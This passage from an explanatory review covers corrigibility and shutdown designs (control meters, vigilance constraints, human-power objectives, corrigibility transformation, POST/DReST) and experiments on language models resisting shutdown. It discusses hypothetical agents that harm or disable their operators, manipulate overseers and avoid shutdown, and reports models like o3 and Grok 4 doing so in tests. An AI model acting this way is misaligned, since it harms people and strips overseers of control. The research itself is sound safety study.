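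That second rule would protect the operators better than the switch-access utility does. It resembles Holtman's operations center, except that Nayebi's agent receives no compensation for being stopped, so disabling the people whose approval it needs would leave it worse off.

### What changes over several rounds

Nayebi's multi-step version repeats the game for T rounds and adds a "control meter" from 0 to 1. Each action raises the meter by an amount designers set based on how risky they think the action is. A corrigible agent must not raise the meter's expected level above what it would be if the agent did nothing. In principle, this rule could cover harm to the operators, but only if designers have already recognized that an action threatens the operators.

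The meter also has no effect on the agent's choices. Nayebi (2026) explains that it is part of neither the reward nor the environment, and is used only to prove a bound on the loss of control. The human in the model can still reply in every round, so the multi-step version leaves the same gap as the single-round version.

It does address subagents, by requiring every system the agent starts to have the same five utilities. This works when starting a subagent is an explicit action, but it doesn't settle what else should count as a subagent, which was the difficulty with the boulder in Armstrong's gridworld.

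Theorem 3 concerns an agent that maximizes the sum of its utilities over all the rounds and discounts later rounds by a factor γ. With perfect estimates and planning, the theorem gives a zero probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty. With errors, the bound on that probability grows with the following sum, which has one term for each round:

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ...

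If γ is 0.05, five rounds are enough to multiply the effect of an error by about 168,000.

The theorem also assumes that what the agent loses by breaking a rule now is greater than anything it could gain from this in later rounds. For the impact rule, the condition is:

c × α4 − 2B × α5 > (2γ ÷ (1 − γ)) × (α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B × α5)

Nayebi writes that designers can meet such conditions by increasing the weights when γ is below 1/3, or below a stricter limit if c is less than 1. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, or capping their size.

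The limit is in fact lower, because the ranking forces the other weights up along with α4. The left side is always less than α4, and the first four weights on the right add up to more than 4.5 × α4, so γ must be below 0.1. With the plant's weights, γ must be below about 0.004, so the agent almost ignores the next round. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996 in their gridworlds.

Clipping can extend this proof only to cases where γ is below 1/2. If designers clip every round's total to between −M and M, breaking a rule can lower the agent's total for the current round by at most 2M. The proof has to allow for a later gain of up to 2M × γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is at least 2M when γ is 1/2 or more.

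The other parts of Theorem 3 are also weak in practice. For an agent that follows the rules, the chance that the control meter rises above a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For a level of 0.5 and ten rounds, this upper limit is 98.8%.

A further part aims to show that people end up no worse off than if they had shut the agent down immediately. Its bound is useful only if the expected task utility in every safe round is at least B. Since B is also the most a round can be worth, every safe round would have to be worth exactly B, and the bound would then allow no error.

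Theorem 1 is much more convincing, although it covers only one round with a human who can reply.

### Making vigilance a constraint

An obedient agent can still leave people worse off. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 to people, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and obeys, and the result is −2. To prove that people benefit from the design, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is vigilant and asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse.

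Carey and Everitt make the agent responsible for preserving humans' ability to intervene. Their constrained optimization picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that guarantee vigilance, obedience and caution, the three parts of shutdown instructability. If any such policy exists, the algorithm will find one. The method needs no penalty weight because it rules out any policy that breaks a condition, however much extra reward that policy would bring.

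Suppose again that the finished task has a 0.7 chance of being worth 100 to people and a 0.3 chance of being worth −100, but that a warning light now shows which it will be. Healthy operators request shutdown in the bad cases. If the agent has knocked them out, nobody requests shutdown when the light warns of a bad outcome, so the plan violates vigilance and the algorithm rejects it, which protects the operators. Obedience protects the cable between the button and the agent, since a shutdown request has to get through.

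How well it protects people depends on what information counts as available to them, because unconscious operators can't see a warning light. If the designers' model treats them as having no information, the comparison is between the average value of continuing, which is 40, and that of stopping, which is 0. The operators then count as vigilant even though they never ask for a shutdown.

Caution still rules out the fumes if the injury is worth −40 to people, because stopping right after it would leave them at −40 and caution requires at least 0. A harmless sedative would pass all three conditions. People would then get 40 on average, compared with 70 if the operators had stayed awake. Carey and Everitt's guarantee would hold, because 40 is above 0, but nobody would be in control. To prevent this, the model has to include what the operators would have seen if awake.

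Carey and Everitt also describe a looser version of the algorithm that only requires the agent to shut down whenever it should, whether or not anybody asks. This permits an agent that manipulates people into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. The agent shuts down at the right times, but if these people later decide they want it to obey them, they cannot make it do so.

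The main obstacle to the stricter version is that two of its conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that if designers had that function, they could build an agent to maximize it, and instructions would be much less useful. A corrigible agent was supposed to remain safe even when its designers got the utilities wrong, so Carey and Everitt don't consider an algorithm that needs the correct utilities a satisfactory solution. Nayebi's proofs of human benefit depend on the same knowledge, because they assume that the task reward is the human's own utility.

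Carey and Everitt hope that other methods can approximate the conditions. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, designers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences, and tools that examine the agent's internal workings might detect lies. AUP could help keep shutdown safe by favoring small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with certainty.

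Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but designers still have to define what counts as shutdown. The definition is easy for a machine with a plug and much harder for an agent that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

### Objectives based on human power

An agent might preserve people's control without knowing what they want by preserving their ability to pursue many different goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose basing an AI system's decisions on a measure of this ability, which they call power. After analyzing simple situations and running a learning experiment in a gridworld, they conclude that such a system might be safer than one that maximizes an external reward, and still very beneficial.

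*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes two ways to use a measure of this kind. Designers could give the agent some other goal and add the constraint that total human power must never fall, or must never fall below its starting level. It may be impossible to satisfy such a constraint. Alternatively, the agent can pursue human power directly but "softly", by choosing actions at random with probabilities that favor the more empowering ones:

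probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β × Q)

Here Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the agent expects after the action, and β sets how strongly the agent favors higher Q. A very high β would be risky because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and the agent might sacrifice those to increase the measured ones.

A low β has its own risk, because the agent always has some chance of choosing any action. Suppose the plant's agent has only two options, and venting the fumes scores 2 bits lower than the harmless plan. With β = 1, the agent vents the fumes 20% of the time. With β = 5, it does so about once in a thousand choices, and with β = 10, about once in a million.

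A penalty on lost power could use a cruder measure of power, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. If two operators can each bring about eight different outcomes in the plant, one of which is stopping the agent, each has 3 bits of power. The agent keeps its ordinary reward but loses a fixed amount for every bit of power that people lose.

| | Bits lost | Agent's advantage without the penalty | Penalty per bit needed |
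|---|---|---|---|
| Vent the fumes, version A | 6 | 31 | more than 5.2 |
| Vent the fumes, version B | 6 | 25 | more than 4.2 |
| Cut the cable | 0.39 | 28 | more than 73 |

Unconscious operators can't do anything, so an agent that disables them is penalized for all 6 bits. Cutting the cable leaves each operator with seven of eight outcomes, a loss of only 0.19 bits. This kind of penalty protects people much better than it protects the switch, which is the reverse of Nayebi's switch-access utility. A penalty of 10 per bit would make the agent spare the operators and cut the cable.

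An agent that pursues human power as an end in itself may also resist being stopped. Heitzig and Potham report that their objective can lead a system to refuse to be paused or destroyed, and possibly to manipulate people's beliefs. If a running system adds to people's power, pausing it takes some of that power away. They suggest making the system assume there is a small chance that it will start to act randomly, or even to minimize human power. The system would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it.

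Heitzig and Potham also list a redistribution of power between people among the possible effects. An agent could thus offset its overseers' loss of power by empowering someone else. Suppose uninterrupted production would give each of the plant's 100 customers an extra 0.1 bits of power, for a total of 10. If the agent adds up everyone's power, disabling the two operators takes away 6 bits but still raises the total by 4. A measure that gave more weight to large losses could reverse this result, but the designers would have to decide how many customers' convenience is worth one operator's ability to act. They leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since these effects occur only when they increase human power as a whole.

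## Newer designs that give the agent no reason to prefer or avoid shutdown

Two newer designs, like Armstrong's, aim to remove the agent's gain from disabling its overseers instead of outweighing that gain with penalties. One rewards the agent as if it could refuse any request to stop, and the other trains it to have no preference about how long it runs.

### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn an existing goal into one that lets people change it. Hudson calls such a change an update and treats shutdown as an update whose new goal is to shut down immediately. Only updates that arrive through "proper" channels count, and designers can define those channels as broadly or narrowly as they like.

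The idea is that an agent pays to prevent updates only because it can't simply refuse them. If it could ignore its off-switch for free, it would have no reason to spend anything on unplugging it. The construction has three steps:

1. Give the agent a free veto. Every action now comes in two forms, one that refuses any proper update and one that accepts it.
2. For each action, predict the total reward the agent would collect under its original goal if it refused updates and carried on.
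3. Pay the agent that prediction at once, whether or not it refuses, and add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.

new reward = predicted value of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent cares only about its immediate reward and has no reason to protect its goal. Long-term consequences still matter because the prediction includes them. The agent earns the bonus for being ready to accept an update even if none arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

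In the plant example, with δ set to 1, the values are:

| | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless plan | 100 | 70 | 100 | 101 |
| Harmful plan, version A | 101 | 101 | 101 | 102 |
| Harmful plan, version B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

In version B, an agent with the original goal and a veto would leave the operators alone but ignore them. With the new goal, it still leaves them alone and also obeys them.

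Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. The new goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would be the same if proper signals never changed its goal. Until the first such signal, an agent with the new goal also performs as well as one with the original goal, provided the world doesn't respond to which goal the agent has.

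The method also avoids managing the news. In the surge example, where operators stop the agent only when it is doing dangerously well, Hudson's prediction assumes that the agent refuses to stop. Before the bonus, the plans therefore have the same values as under causal indifference, and the agent gains nothing by disabling the operators. Designers can give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it acts, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own beliefs or goal.

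Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal square, and each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless it first pressed a button to disable the tile. One tile sent a proper signal, which the agent could veto, and the other sent an improper signal. When only the proper tile was active, agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile sent the signal. Ordinary agents accepted shutdown in 8% of runs, and a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents with no veto disabled the tile in 80% of runs, as the theory predicts.

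In the second gridworld, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the new goal accepted 98% of updates, while ordinary agents rejected 95%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates still picked about five unripe fruits per run, but almost never under supervision.

### Gains that survive the transformation

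The new goal doesn't protect the operators in version A, where venting the fumes scores 102 and the harmless plan 101. The agent still qualifies as corrigible under Hudson's definition, because it would vent the fumes even if the operators' signals could never change its goal. It also earns its bonus for being ready to obey the operators, even though they are unconscious. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so loses it no utility, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting proper signals lowers its utility, but in version A disrupting them saves money.

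People who use improper channels are also at risk. In the first gridworld, Hudson counted disabling the improper tile as correct behavior. Suppose the plant's operators would cut the power 80% of the time if the agent refused to stop, and the designers haven't made the power supply a proper channel. The predicted value of the harmless plan falls to 76, as it did with Armstrong's detonator, so the agent vents the fumes even in version B. It does so because of how the operators would respond to a refusal, even though it would have obeyed them. Making the power supply a proper channel would require giving the agent a way to keep running when somebody cuts the power.

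Hudson adds a penalty for creating subagents that don't accept updates, and gives each agent a veto over updates to all the agents it has created. Designers must list the actions that create such subagents, and Hudson acknowledges that this requires a definition that nobody has yet.

Carey and Everitt's other conditions, vigilance and caution, have to come from the original goal. Hudson also warns that an agent may do permanent damage before anybody updates it.

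### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, ending when it shuts down. The agent may prefer one ten-hour run to another, but it must have no preference between a ten-hour run and a twenty-hour one. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

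The theorems that make shutdown look like a hard problem assume that an agent's preferences are complete, so that a slight improvement to either option breaks a tie. POST drops this assumption. A POST agent that chooses at random between a short run that makes 5 paperclips and a long run that makes 9 would still choose at random if the long run made 90. Thornley compares this to a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but always takes mint chocolate chip over plain mint.

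A competent agent wouldn't resist shutdown at random, because outside a toy problem every option leaves some chance of every lifespan. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, a POST agent ignores how likely each lifespan is and scores an option by its value at each one:

score = sum over lifespans of (expected utility of the option, given that lifespan)

Suppose a run in the plant either ends early, which is worth 0 under every plan, or lasts until the task is finished. The harmless plan scores 0 + 100 = 100. Venting the fumes scores 101 in version A and 95 in version B. The compensation term produced the same values, so this design also removes the agent's gain of 30 and leaves the direct gain.

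### Training agents to randomize over lifespans

Thornley, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a training reward for this called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), and tried it on simple agents. The agent plays the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1) ÷ k) × c ÷ m

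Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this lifespan, k is the number of lifespans available, and m is the most it could collect in the lifespan it chose. Dividing by m means a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one.

The first factor reduces the reward for repeating a choice. If λ is 0.9 and an agent with two possible lifespans has chosen the long one in all of its first four rounds, then in the fifth it gets 0.81 times the normal reward for choosing the long one again and 1.23 times for choosing the short one. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember what it chose, so its best strategy is to choose at random and then collect as much as possible.

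Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this behavior carries over to gridworlds the agent has never seen. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. Each gridworld had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The team measured usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the lifespan it chose, and neutrality as the randomness of that choice in bits. Neutrality is 1 for an even split between two lifespans and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

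| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on the test set, although the ordinary agents did better on the gridworlds they had trained in. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the DReST agents' random choices reduce overfitting. In these gridworlds, as in the Correction gridworld used to test attainable utility preservation, the agent delays shutdown by stepping on a square, and no person blocks it.

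### Overseers who don't shorten the run

POST concerns only when the agent shuts down. Suppose the plant's operators never stop the agent but have a 0.3 chance of slowing it down, so that the finished task is worth 50 instead of 100. Every run now has the same length, and the agent compares plans as any expected-utility maximizer would:

Harmless plan: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85

Harmful plan: 101 in version A, 95 in version B

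The agent gains 15 by removing the operators and keeps all of it. It vents the fumes in both versions. Hudson's method can handle this case if the order to slow down is a proper update, because the prediction then assumes that the agent refuses the order.

Thornley deliberately limits the condition to shutdown, which he suggests defining as the receipt of a specific signal. A robot that was neutral about every kind of incapacitation wouldn't try to avoid traffic when crossing a road. His general answer to misbehavior is that people can shut the agent down, retrain it and try again. This also works if the agent responds badly to being slowed down, as long as somebody can still send the shutdown signal.

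Thornley gives a similar answer for an overseer who is merely in the way. He imagines a paperclip-making agent that builds its factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is the most convenient. The agent isn't trying to prevent shutdown, so Thornley recommends having several separate ways to shut it down, since it is very unlikely to block all of them by chance. In version A, this would preserve people's control if someone outside the control room also had a switch, but it wouldn't save the operators. The prospect of shutdown wouldn't deter the agent either. Thornley accepts that a neutral agent would steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if theft made shutdown almost certain and cost it a further $100.

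He also recommends training agents to dislike resisting shutdown, and thinks even a weak and patchy aversion would help. In version A, an aversion worth more than 1 would be enough. If the operators slow the agent down, the aversion would have to be worth more than 16.

Managing the news is a harder case. In the surge example, a POST agent values the plans as the compensated agent did, so it still gains by venting the fumes beforehand. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents have this incentive, but argues that they can act on it only by committing themselves before the news arrives, which requires a sacrifice. Once a surge has begun, venting the fumes would gain the agent nothing and lose it 5, but the same loss doesn't deter it from venting them in advance. Thornley adds that the agent won't sacrifice anything to hide such preparations, so people are likely to notice them, which helps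 if they do so before the fumes reach them.

POST doesn't guarantee safe subagents either. A reply in the discussion of a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes this but argues that the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to build others in secret.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions whether agents need such unusual preferences. He compares a capable agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. An agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason to obey just because someone asked.

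Thornley argues for POST on the grounds that designers may fail to produce such an agent. They may reward the wrong behavior, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it learned. An aversion to resisting shutdown is also complicated to teach, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts, for example, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. The length of a run is much easier to observe and reward.

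Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after they have urgently told it to stop. This is a fair point about agents that have heard a request, but the plant's agent acts before anyone makes one, so it would have to care about the operators without being told. In version A, an ordinary agent that counts their injury as a loss of 20 still vents the fumes, while the same loss is more than enough to stop an agent with POST. POST and concern for the operators therefore work better together.

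Thorstad also objects that neutrality wastes useful work. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3 but still receives a perfect usefulness score. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would average 100 and the neutral one 51, and Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail.

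Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense. They expect agents outside simple gridworlds to act as though they couldn't affect how long they run, so the agents could still make long-term investments. Designers can weight the possible lifespans so that the agent plans for a long run. The agent still won't give anything up to extend its run, but people who want more work from it can let it run longer. Nobody has yet measured how much total work such agents do.

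Hudson objects that a neutral agent's choices can depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely lifespans, which could make the agent perform badly or resist correction.

### Language models and shutdown

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns experiments on language models. The most comprehensive experiment he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, gave thirteen models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in the OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad argues that these results do little to support claims about catastrophe, because nobody would have come to harm, they came from one study of one task, the stubborn resistance came mainly from one model, and researchers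 at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

A larger test has since weakened Thorstad's points about a single task and a single model. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check whether each request was genuine. Across three settings, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests. The highest rate for any model in a single setting was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, citing unfinished work. In the setting where Qwen reached 11.7%, removing the way to check requests raised its rate to 47.5% and Fable 5's from 0% to 23.0%, which supports Thorstad's view that unclear requests explain much of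 the resistance.

These tests measure whether an agent obeys a request after it arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that the experiments show resistance is possible but not how common it is in real use.

Cullen and colleagues used DReST, a successor of indifference, to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the gridworlds. They then gave it 100 prompts in which it could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer. It did so in 47% of them, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. That result is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to choose at random would score about 50%.

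The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. Its prompts let a model make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every lifespan, a trade that raises its expected score. DReST reduced the average probability of making this trade from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. Random choice doesn't explain Llama's drop, because it would have moved the probability toward 0.5. But Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every lifespan, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the effect on its score.

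The same paper lists only two other proposals for shutdownable agents that researchers have tested experimentally: Hudson's method and safe interruptibility. Hudson ran tests only in gridworlds and names language models as a next step. Overman and Bayati adapt attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty, to language-model agents, but their version targets the overall rate of undesirable outcomes.
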